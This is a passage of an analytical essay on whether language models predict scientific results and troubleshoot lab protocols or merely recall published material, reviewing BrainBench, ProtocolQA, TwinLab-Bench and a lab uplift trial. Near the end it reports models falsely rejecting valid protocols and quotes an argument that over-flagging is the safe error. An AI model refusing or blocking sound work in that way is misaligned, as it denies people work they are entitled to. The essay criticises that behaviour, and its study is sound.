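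The experts also worked without references. Luo and colleagues excluded people who admitted using outside help and dropped any answer where the person recognised the study. These rules are sensible, but the researchers could not ask a model which abstracts it recognised, so they had to look for indirect signs that it had seen them.

Their main check compares two measures of the same text. One is how far a standard compression program, zlib, can shrink it. The program knows nothing about neuroscience and only exploits repetition within the text. The other is perplexity, a measure of how much the text surprises the model:

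perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word, given the words before it)

If a model gave every token (a word or part of a word) in a passage a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. The check divides the passage's compressed size by its perplexity. A high ratio means that the text is hard to compress but the model predicts it well, which suggests that the model has memorised it.

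The Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the web, showed signs of memorisation on this measure, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. The researchers also compared scientific papers they knew were in some models' training data with papers they knew were not, and the ratios for the two groups overlapped heavily. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store a paper they have seen once as part of a general pattern instead of word for word. That may be right, but the overlap means the check can't tell a paper the model was trained on from one it wasn't. It can rule out that the models had seen the abstracts many times, but not that they had seen them once.

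Reading an abstract once during training might be enough to affect a model's answer. To get a BrainBench question right, a model only has to find the real abstract slightly less surprising than a nearly identical fake. A small effect from training could make that difference without making the ratio look unusual. A more sensitive check would be to compare the model's accuracy on BrainBench pairs made from papers known to be in its training data with its accuracy on pairs made from papers known not to be.

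The date check is a test for leaks through preprints. A paper from January 2023 is more likely than one from October to have had a preprint online before the models' training data ended. If preprints had helped, the models should have found the earlier abstracts easier. For the three largest models, the correlation between date and difficulty was practically zero, between −0.03 and 0.03. With 200 abstracts, the check could easily miss a true correlation of about 0.1, so it rules out a strong effect but not a weak one.

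The cutoff dates of the models' training data are better evidence. The data for Galactica, Llama 2 and Falcon ended between July and December 2022, before the journal published any of the abstracts. The cutoff for Mistral, the other family of models, is unknown. By the formula above, contamination would explain the whole 18-point gap only if the models had retained the results of about 98 of the 200 studies. Most of the models could have learned those results only from preprints or similar early versions.

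The most convincing check is to test a model that cannot have seen the answers. Luo and colleagues trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench abstracts. The smallest scored 63%, level with the experts, and the largest scored 72%. With 200 questions, the margin of error on the larger score is about six points either way, so that model's lead over the experts' average is probably real, but its lead over the 66.2% could be chance. Its lead over the average is about nine points, half of the main models' 18-point lead. The other nine points may come from size rather than contamination, because the main models were roughly ten to more than two hundred times as large.

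### Predicting experiments or recognising scientific prose

If the models hadn't read the results, they may have told the real abstracts from the fakes by knowing enough neuroscience to judge which result was likely. Or they may have relied on the writing style, since an edited abstract might sound slightly unnatural even when it makes sense.

To test this, Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences with the altered results, without the background and methods, and scores fell sharply. When they mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, the models did better than with no context but worse than with the real context. So the models were using information about the particular study, and odd wording in the altered sentences can't explain most of their success.

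A model could use the context without really predicting the experiment, though. The opening of an abstract often hints at what the researchers expected to find, and journals tend to publish findings that match those expectations, so a model could do well by choosing the result that best fits the opening. The experts could do this too, but nobody has measured how much it helped either side. The experts never saw the altered sentences on their own, so we also don't know how much the wording contributed to the gap.

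The scoring also differed between people and models. The neuroscientists read both abstracts and chose one, whereas for the models, the researchers calculated the perplexity of each version separately and counted the less surprising one as the answer. This method picks up very faint preferences, including some that might not affect a model's answer if it were asked to choose. A forced choice also makes people act on faint preferences, but only on those they notice. Versions of the models tuned for conversation did worse than the originals. Luo and colleagues suspect that the tuning harms scientific inference, but it may just make perplexity a poorer measure of a model's knowledge.

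*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) compared models' perplexity on pairs of sentences that differed in one or a few key words, using tests of grammar and similar skills. The key words influenced the difference in perplexity but never fully explained it, so the models were also responding to something else. If the same is true of BrainBench, a model may prefer the real abstract partly for reasons that have little to do with the result.

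A follow-up study seemed to make the puzzle worse. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (November 2024) trained small models on the same neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order, then tested them on reversed BrainBench abstracts. These models did at least as well as the ones trained on normal text, and the largest beat the experts, even though no neuroscientist could learn the field from reversed text. The researchers concluded that language models are "general pattern learning machines" and warned against treating their success as evidence of human-like processing.

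Reversing a text keeps all of its information, so the experiment doesn't show that the models only match surface patterns. If papers on a brain region usually report that damage to it impairs memory, a model could still learn that regularity from the reversed text, or it could learn the habits of scientific prose.

The result is also less surprising than it looks. The probability of a whole text doesn't depend on the direction in which one works it out. For a text with two parts, A and B:

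P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

A perfect learner would therefore find a text equally surprising in either direction. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved this for any word order and used it to correct the earlier study. That study had split the reversed text into different tokens and left out the marker that should begin each text, so its forward and backward models were not directly comparable. The researchers fixed both errors, trained 27 new models, and found that forward and backward models still performed similarly on BrainBench.

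BrainBench has a good reply to the charge of mere pattern matching. It argues that a neuroscientist's intuition also comes from years of absorbing patterns in how methods lead to results, and that a model has simply absorbed more of them. It doubts that prediction in neuroscience is a chain of deductions. It also reports that the models were more accurate when the difference in perplexity was larger, as one would expect if that difference carried real information about the answer. If a model reliably prefers true findings to false ones, a researcher choosing between two experiments may not care how it does so.

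That reply works only if the patterns are about the brain, because patterns in prose won't help a researcher who has no finished abstract to show the model. A third person could easily test this by rewriting both versions of each abstract so that neither kept the original wording. If the models still beat the neuroscientists, that would be much better evidence of prediction. As it stands, BrainBench shows that the models could pick out published findings better than neuroscientists working alone and mostly outside their closest specialties. "Predicting neuroscience results" is a stronger claim, because the test-taker always has the real result on the page.

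### Later tests of predicting results

BrainBench can't settle the question for current models. The main models in the study date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones were probably trained on the 2023 abstracts. Companies also rarely give outsiders the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Later researchers have used different tests. In most of them, the model makes a prediction without seeing the real abstract.

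SciPredict, the closest successor to BrainBench, describes an experiment and asks for the outcome. The best model led experts by six points, compared with 18 for the average model on BrainBench. The questions and scoring differ too much to say how much of the change comes from removing the abstracts.

Experts' confidence was a much better guide to their accuracy than the models' confidence was. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. In BrainBench, the models' confidence did track their accuracy, but the researchers calculated confidence from perplexity instead of asking the models to rate it. A laboratory that can afford to run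 only a few experiments might reasonably prefer the expert, even though the best model is right slightly more often overall.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the end of the model's training data, so leaked results can't explain the high correlation. However, GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. Predicting survey answers may also suit a language model unusually well, since it is trained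 on so much of what people write.

The strongest protection against leaked results is to run new experiments. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then ran the changed programs and compared the results with models' predictions. No model could have read these results, but the experiments used old public competitions, so a model may well have read about similar changes to similar programs. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the effect right 82% of the time and explained about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra got the direction right 76% of the time, with an R² of 0.38. All five models underestimated large effects.

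| Test | What the test-taker predicts | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Which of two abstracts is real | 81.4% on average | 63.4% |
| SciPredict | The outcome of a described experiment | 14% to 26% | About 20% |
| Survey experiments | The size of 469 effects | GPT-4 about level with pooled forecasts | Pooled forecasts |
| Machine-learning experiments | The change in a program's score | Right direction up to 82% of the time | Not tested |

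The machine-learning study is the only one of the four with models from late 2026, and it has no expert baseline. Bansal and colleagues have released their ideas and results, so other researchers could ask machine-learning engineers to make the same predictions. The researchers would need to do this before the next generation of models is trained on the answers.

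## Separating recall of published protocols from reasoning

A model's training data may include the protocol behind a test question even if it doesn't include the question itself. Many troubleshooting tests start from a published protocol. The question writer introduces an error, describes the failed result and asks for the fix. A model can answer correctly by recalling the original protocol, without working out why the experiment failed.

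### Finding an error by comparison

The BCA assay is a routine way to measure how much protein a sample contains. The reagent turns from green to purple, and more protein gives a deeper purple. A common protocol calls for 30 minutes at 37 °C. Suppose a question writer changes the temperature to 4 °C, adds that every sample stayed pale green, and asks what the student should fix.

A biologist might reason from the result that the samples didn't have time to turn purple, because the colour depends on a reaction between the protein and copper in the reagent, and cold slows that reaction. A model trained on the original protocol can find the error by comparing the two texts, without using any chemistry or knowing that the assay failed.

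An easy check is to leave out the failed result and ask the model which step is wrong. If its score hardly drops, the model isn't using the result to find the error. Experts would have to take the shortened version too, because an experienced biologist would also find 4 °C odd without seeing the result.

A model's recall of published protocols can range from specific to general. The model may have stored one protocol almost word for word, or it may have learned from hundreds of BCA protocols that the incubation is usually warm. An experienced biologist has much the same general knowledge.

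Four changes to the question would help to separate comparison from understanding.

| Change to the question | What comparison with the published protocol suggests | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol is a laboratory's own and has never been online | Nothing, because there is no original to recall | The step that explains the pale samples |
| The student incubates for two hours at room temperature | The step is wrong | The step is fine, because the extra time makes up for the lower temperature |
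| The samples contain a reducing agent, which turns the reagent purple even without protein | The standard protocol is fine | Remove the agent first or use a different assay |
| The student must also give the cause | The protocol says 37 °C | The reaction was too slow in the cold |

### ProtocolQA and its expert baselines

The best-known test of this type is ProtocolQA, which FutureHouse released in 2024 as part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. On the original multiple-choice version, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81%, so the two were about level.

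OpenAI later rewrote 108 of the questions so that test-takers had to answer in their own words. The protocols are common published ones, and the company describes the errors as "egregious". Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took this version. Their median score was 42%, and their pooled answers gave a consensus baseline of 54%. Every model in OpenAI's August 2025 report, including the best, o3, scored below both figures.

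This is surprising if models mostly find errors by comparison. Egregious errors in common protocols should be the easiest to find by recall, and the models could also browse the web, except for a list of blocked sites. Perhaps they remembered the protocols too vaguely to compare them, or found a difference but not the one that explained the result. OpenAI doesn't say whether the experts could look anything up. The result is also for models from August 2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger.

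Comparing the two versions gives another rough measure of how much answer options help. The experts' score fell by 37 points, from 79% to 42%, which shows that experts can lose nearly half their score without the options. The best model's score fell by more than 39 points, from 81% for o1-preview to below 42% for o3, even though o3 is the stronger model. Because different people took the two versions, we can't conclude that the model lost more than the experts.

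BioLP-bench, another test from 2024, has a similar design. According to *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), its protocols each contain a serious planted error, and the model has to find the faulty step. Human experts scored 38% and o1-preview scored 36%. These scores are about half of what each achieved on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, where they were also nearly level. The experts were graduate students, so the human baseline may be low.

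The two tests' scores match less closely for models. Some pairs of models with similar scores on ProtocolQA differ by a factor of two on BioLP-bench. If both tests measured troubleshooting well, their scores should correlate more closely. At least one of the tests must be measuring something else, such as skill at choosing among answer options.

### Protocols that models can't have read

The most direct way to rule out recall is to use a protocol that was never public. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, does this for some of its tasks. It has more than 1,900 tasks, including 125 in ProtocolQA2, a new version of ProtocolQA. For these, biologists took protocols from public collections or submitted their own, some of which were unpublished. They introduced an error that would clearly make the experiment fail, such as a changed incubation temperature.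 Models are asked for only one important error because they otherwise tend to suggest several changes.

Scores were 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. The drop doesn't measure how much of the old scores came from recall, because LABBench2 replaced multiple choice with free-form answers, used longer protocols, and made models find some of the information in files or on the web. The drop also covers tasks unrelated to protocols, such as reading figures. Laurent and colleagues pool the published and unpublished protocols into one score, so their results can't show how much publication helped. They also report no human scores.

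OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench relies entirely on material that isn't online. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. They wrote three questions for each protocol, each describing a realistic mistake in carrying it out, such as poor technique when breaking up a tissue sample, and the failure that followed.

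The altered steps also make comparison with the published protocol a hindrance rather than a help. A model that has memorized the published version will find several differences, most of them harmless, and may identify the wrong one as the fault.

Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and every model scored below their 80th percentile, which OpenAI reports as 36.4%. That is a stricter standard than the median used for ProtocolQA, because only about three of the twelve experts can have scored that high. A model just below 36.4% could still have beaten most of the panel.

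The same report includes a set of unpublished multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, meaning practical knowledge that people rarely write down. OpenAI made the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

| Test in OpenAI's August 2025 report | Source material | Format | Expert score | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Common published protocols | Free-form | Median 42% | All below |
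| TroubleshootingBench | Protocols not available online | Free-form | 80th percentile 36.4% | All below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Unpublished questions | Multiple choice | 80th percentile 63% | All above |

If the models' main advantage were recall of published material, they should have done best against experts on ProtocolQA. Instead they did best on an unpublished test, where they beat the 80th percentile of experts but not the experts' consensus score of 80%. That test was also the only one with answer options. Answer format fits this pattern better than recall does, but we can't be sure from three tests with different questions and different experts.

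A model's lower score on private protocols isn't enough to show that it had relied on memory, because those protocols were apparently harder for human experts too. At least half of the ProtocolQA expert panel scored 42% or more, while about four-fifths of the panel for TroubleshootingBench, which uses the private protocols, scored below 36.4%.

A better study would give the same experts and models both published and unpublished protocols containing the same kinds of errors. Suppose a model scores 70% on the published protocols and 52% on the unpublished ones, while experts score 50% and 45%. The model's lead falls from 20 points to 7, so 13 points of it depended on publication. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for laboratory protocols.

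### Errors and changes from real laboratories

A model may catch an error that a question writer inserted into a published protocol because it has memorized the correct original. But if the scientists made the error in their own protocol, a correct version may not exist, and a model that has memorized the protocol will have memorized the error too.

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both types of error. The researchers introduced errors into 2,000 protocols from public sources. They also collected 259 faulty protocols that student teams had written for iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition, and specialists corrected them. Each model had to name the type of error and repair the protocol. Two language models then scored the repairs, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

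DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right type for 51% of the introduced errors and 44% of the students' errors. Its average repair score was 36 on the introduced errors and 40 on the students' errors. If it had worked mainly by comparing protocols with remembered originals, both its accuracy and its repair score should have been much lower on the students' errors. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but these results suggest that exact recall contributed little.

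The results for deleted steps support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5 identified this type of error 78% of the time, but its repairs scored only 39. A model that remembered the original protocol could have copied the missing step back in. Claude's repairs scored highest, at 61, when the researchers had replaced a reagent or a setting, as in the BCA example. Knowing the usual value is often enough to fix that type of error.

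Sivakumar and colleagues work at Benchling, which runs a platform where biologists keep their protocols. They compared published protocols with versions that users had deliberately modified for new experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks. At least two PhD scientists with three or more years' experience reviewed each task. The model receives the published protocol with the question, so remembering it is no advantage. The model has to work out what to change and how the change affects later steps.

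Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34% and 47%. Models did better at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion than at tasks that called for tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would consider best. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the weaker results on troubleshooting and adapting procedures.

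On these tasks, the models seem to have lacked knowledge that people pick up at the bench and don't publish, which complicates the usual criticism that models recall well but reason badly. An expert who supplies that knowledge is also recalling it, but from years of failed experiments rather than from text.

No experts took the test, so we can't tell from the model's 59.2% whether it is better or worse than they are. That score isn't necessarily poor, since the typical scientist scored only 42% on open-ended ProtocolQA. The scores also depend on which model grades the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra was the original grader, and when Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, its own score rose by 10.6 points, while the other models' scores rose by 2.5 to 7.3.

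### Correct protocols and changed conditions

Most of these tests contain only faulty protocols, so a test-taker who treats every unusual step as a mistake can score well. That habit causes trouble in a laboratory, where people adapt protocols all the time.

Suppose a test has 100 faulty protocols and 100 correct ones. A model flags 90 of the faulty ones and 60 of the correct ones, while experts flag 70 of the faulty ones and 10 of the correct ones. On the faulty protocols alone, the model leads by 90% to 70%. Over the whole test, the model classifies 130 of the 200 protocols correctly and the experts classify 160 correctly, so the experts lead by 80% to 65%.

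Some researchers have measured false alarms. *PhysDox* (2026) covers protocols for measuring signals from the body. Models wrongly rejected about 21% of 232 valid protocols across four model variants, and a method that gave them tools reduced this to about 14%. *AEGIS* (2026) tested models on programs for robots that move liquids between containers. Without a set of written rules to consult, GPT-4o flagged ten of eleven supposedly correct programs. Two turned out to contain a real fault, which leaves eight false alarms on nine sound programs. With the rules, each of the five models tested raised only one to three false alarms. GPT-4o is an old model, so its false alarm rate is weak evidence about current ones.

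*AEGIS* argues that flagging too much is "the safe way for a safety checker to be wrong". That is reasonable for software that stops a robot before it ruins a plate of samples, but excusing false alarms in a comparison with experts would hide a real difference in judgement. Experts should review the same protocols, since a cautious specialist may also object to anything unfamiliar.

The people who label the protocols have to decide what counts as an error. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks protocols step by step, doesn't count a step as wrong just because it leaves out an optional detail. Without a rule like this, a model could get credit for listing harmless differences from the version it has memorized.

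The reverse problem arises when the standard step is wrong for the experiment. Few older tests covered this. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) argues that most tests of protocol writing only require a model to restate the original protocol. Its own test includes adapting a protocol to limited resources. *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (2026) isolates the problem for AI agents that keep a memory of past work. It keeps a remembered record fixed and varies the conditions for using it, so an agent can recall the record perfectly and still make the wrong decision.

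Some evidence comes from molecular cloning, in which scientists assemble pieces of DNA into a ring that bacteria can copy. They often cut the DNA with an enzyme that recognises a particular sequence. Some of these enzymes can't cut the DNA if the bacteria that produced it have added chemical tags called methyl groups at that site. A procedure that works with DNA from one bacterial strain may therefore fail with the same DNA sequence from another.

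*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 tasks that each require an AI system to write a cloning protocol, and 11 of them depend mainly on methylation. A simulator ran each protocol and passed it only if it produced the right DNA. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, passed on 27% of attempts. Ignoring methylation was one of the recurring errors. The researchers write that a molecular biologist would ordinarily anticipate these mistakes, but this is their judgement, not a measured baseline.

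Another 15 tasks required the system to decide which pieces of DNA an experiment needed. In one of them, 38 of the 39 designs included correct versions of the same four pieces. None included the fifth, a control that would have ruled out another explanation for the result, although several systems mentioned that explanation in their written answers. The systems could carry out familiar steps accurately, but they did not work out what this experiment required.

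### Changing the answer but not the question

The strongest test of recall so far changes the true answer without changing the text. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) contains 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories in the physical sciences, life sciences and engineering. An AI agent receives what the laboratory had at some point in its work, such as notebooks, data and provisional conclusions. It then designs experiments and requests results, which a second agent supplies using the laboratory's records and programs fitted to its data. The first agent then writes a report, and a third agent compares it with what the laboratory later found.

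For 11 cases, Wan and Zhu changed the hidden cause of the problem but left the material given to the agent unchanged. In the BCA example, this would be like making a spoiled reagent the cause of the pale samples without changing the student's notes. An agent that recalled the original study would give the old answer, and it could find the new one only through new experiments.

In one case, the agent never investigated the relevant part of the problem. In eight of the other ten, its conclusion matched the new cause. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is hard to explain by recall.

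Two further checks support it. Without tools or data, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the published conclusion for none of the 52 tasks. It could name the source of nine, and it scored 43.3 out of 100 on those, almost the same as its 43.2 on the 22 whose source it didn't recognise. Wan and Zhu also tested two models, without allowing experiments, on 33 tasks whose starting material lacked the decisive data. Neither model passed any of them. With experiments allowed, at least one model passed 28 of the 33.

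The agents in TwinLab-Bench could collect new evidence, but a model answering a written troubleshooting question can't, so it may rely far more on memory. TwinLab-Bench therefore shows that models can reason from results when they have them, but not that they do so on ProtocolQA.

It does not show how models compare with scientists either. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0. Wan and Zhu also replayed a route to the answer taken from each laboratory's record, and those routes averaged 97.8. This figure is not an expert baseline, because the routes come from people who had already solved the problem, often with far more time. A scientist starting from the same notebooks would surely score lower.

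### Asking for the cause

A test-taker who fixes the BCA assay by restoring the incubation temperature to 37 °C may not know why the temperature matters. Asking for the reason helps, but a model can recall that too, because textbooks contain reasons as well as protocols.

Markers may also reward fluent writing. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 178 real requests from users of a scientific AI service and had three language models judge the work. On a ten-point scale, the average was 7.33 for communication and 6.22 for scientific accuracy, and all nine models scored higher on communication. The judges flagged overclaiming in 31% of their assessments. An explanation should therefore earn credit only if it contains a specific point that the marker has written down in advance.

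A prediction is harder to recall than an explanation, so the question could ask what would happen if the student moved the same pale samples to 37 °C and looked again after half an hour. Someone who understands that the cold only slowed the reaction will expect purple, while someone who knows only that the protocol says 37 °C will have little to go on. A laboratory can also confirm the answer key in an afternoon by running the experiment.

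The test-taker could instead propose an experiment that would distinguish the suspected cause from the alternatives. Failing to test a suspected cause was a common weakness in TwinLab-Bench. Of the 16 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on tasks that needed experiments, seven failed because it accepted a cause without testing it. In one task, an assay for sugar in oysters read about 30% too low. The model checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the one-microlitre sample transfer, which was delivering only about 70% of the intended amount.

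Experts also make this mistake, for example by blaming the wrong reagent when an experiment fails. To find out whether they make it less often than AI models, a study would need a panel of scientists to work on the same tasks.

### Whether recall should count

The best objection to discounting recall is that experts rely on it too. A biologist who has run a hundred BCA assays knows that 4 °C is wrong without deriving the effect of temperature from chemistry. Much of what people call expertise is memory of past failures, so it would be odd to credit recall in a person but discount it in a model.

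LabCompiler, a system built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, offers some support for this view. One version can consult a memory of lessons from corrected protocols, none of which appeared in the main test. With the memory, the system named the right type for 77% of the students' errors, up from 54%, and its repair score rose from 46 to 56. Lessons from other protocols helped it with protocols it had never seen, roughly as experience helps a scientist.

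Recalled advice can also be what someone needs. The student with pale samples will get the purple color she wants whether the model remembered the fix or worked it out. Sivakumar and colleagues note that routine adjustments make up most day-to-day laboratory work, and that they chose harder tasks for their test.

People who defend the scores are usually talking about the ability to give a correct fix for a standard procedure. Recall is a legitimate part of that ability, and ProtocolQA is a fair test of it if the experts can look up the original protocol. Critics are usually talking about a different ability, diagnosing a failure that nobody has written up. A test of that needs private protocols or real mistakes, along with correct protocols that should be judged correct.

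People who claim that models beat experts at troubleshooting rarely specify whether they mean familiar or unfamiliar failures. For unfamiliar failures, the evidence conflicts even for a single model. o3 beat 94% of the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions came from virologists' own laboratories. But it scored below the 80th percentile of OpenAI's panel of scientists on TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols were also private. The virologists selected correct statements from a list, while OpenAI's panel wrote their own answers. The two tests also covered different subjects and used different experts. Giving one panel both kinds of question would show whether o3 led in virology because it diagnosed the problem or because it recognised the correct statements in the list.

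## Checking whether test scores predict success in the laboratory

Advice about a failed experiment only helps if the experiment then works. A model may correctly identify why a student's PCR gel was blank, but her next gel may also be blank because she pipetted the wrong volume. Tests like VCT and ProtocolQA score only the answer. To find out whether those scores predict success in the laboratory, which is called criterion validity, researchers have to try the advice there and count how many experiments work.

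### What a written test leaves out

In a written question, an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and left out most of what doesn't matter. A student who asks a model for help at the bench has to do all this herself. If she doesn't realise that a faint smear on the gel is a clue, she won't mention it, and the model can't use it. She also has to choose the right tube from a freezer full of similar ones.

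A rough formula shows how this affects a comparison. Let *q* be the chance that the adviser gets the necessary information, *a* the chance that the advice is then right, and *h* the chance that the student carries it out properly:

chance of success = q × a × h

A written test measures only *a*. Suppose the model's advice is right 80% of the time and an experienced colleague's is right 50% of the time. If both always get the information they need and the student carries out half of all advice properly, the experiment works 40% of the time with the model and 25% with the colleague, so the model's 30-point lead shrinks to 15 points. Now suppose that only half of the student's messages to the model include the detail it needs, but the colleague walks over, looks at the gel and spots that detail 90% of the time. The experiment then works 20% of the time with the model and 22.5% with the colleague.

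Some newer tests make the model find the vital detail itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because images chosen for papers may be clearer than what scientists see at the bench. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents a laboratory's records up to the point of a real decision and asked them to commit to the next step. On 20 such tasks, the two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria.

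The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, and a well-written test question usually contains such a hint. However, the criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose credit for choosing a different but equally sensible experiment.

### The Active Site trial

Tests on a computer can't measure *h*, so some researchers have studied people working in laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which complete beginners attempted a common laboratory procedure using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. Early studies like this had at most ten participants.

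A much larger study came from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

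The researchers chose the models partly for their scores on VCT and ProtocolQA. One model, o3, had outscored 94% of virologists on VCT, so the trial comes close to testing whether a model with an expert-level score can help a beginner succeed.

The five tasks were pipetting accurately, growing human cells, cloning DNA, producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

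The trial's main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people who could use models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three-quarters of the time (P = 0.759).

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). However, the researchers compared the groups on four tasks, and four independent comparisons would produce at least one P-value of 0.025 or lower about one time in ten by chance. The group with models also finished the cell culture task about six days earlier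 on average. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

### Why nine completions leave so much open

The trial had 153 participants, but the precision of its main result depends mostly on the nine who completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, and the standard error of its logarithm is roughly

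√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

The 1/4 and 1/5 come from the numbers of completions, and they account for nearly all of the error. Dividing and multiplying 0.79 by about 3.6 gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method and got 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the completion rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. If 40 and 50 people had finished instead of four and five, the same calculation would give 0.60 to 1.03.

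Two more completions in the group with models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, which could have led to headlines that models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

The result is more informative in percentage points. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict it. They forecast that 12% of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27% with models. They may have been right about the ratio, since the trial doesn't rule out 2.25. But they clearly overestimated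 how many novices would finish. They forecast a gain of 15 points, and the trial's 95% interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 6.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to LLMs makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, and it covers single tasks instead of the whole sequence, so it is weaker evidence than a planned result of the same size. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems right for these novices and these models.

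### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the small benefit is that novices lacked manual skills that text can't teach. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. On this view, the models' advice was as good as their test scores suggested, but the participants struggled to carry it out.

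The cloning task seemed to support this. Sixty people in the group with models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most failures appeared to happen during the lab work.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked what people had used. Many had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. Even 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful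 in their lab work.

Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill. A model could solve this problem on a screen, but the models frequently gave wrong advice about it. So part of the contrast between o3's VCT score and the trial's result comes from the quality of the advice, *a* in the formula. A high score on virology troubleshooting evidently didn't guarantee good advice on a different written problem from the same kind of work.

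How novices prompted the models also mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 performed much worse with poor prompts than models from 2026. In the trial, 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of the cells might have given the model more information than a beginner's description. But uploading more pictures or using the models more didn't predict success in cell culture, so telling people to use the models more might not have helped.

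### Similar models on written tasks

Models of the same generation helped novices much more on written and computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, with models that included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people without a science background worked through the written questions, switching between using models and only the internet. The other 47 knew some programming and worked on longer computer-based tasks, mostly one each.

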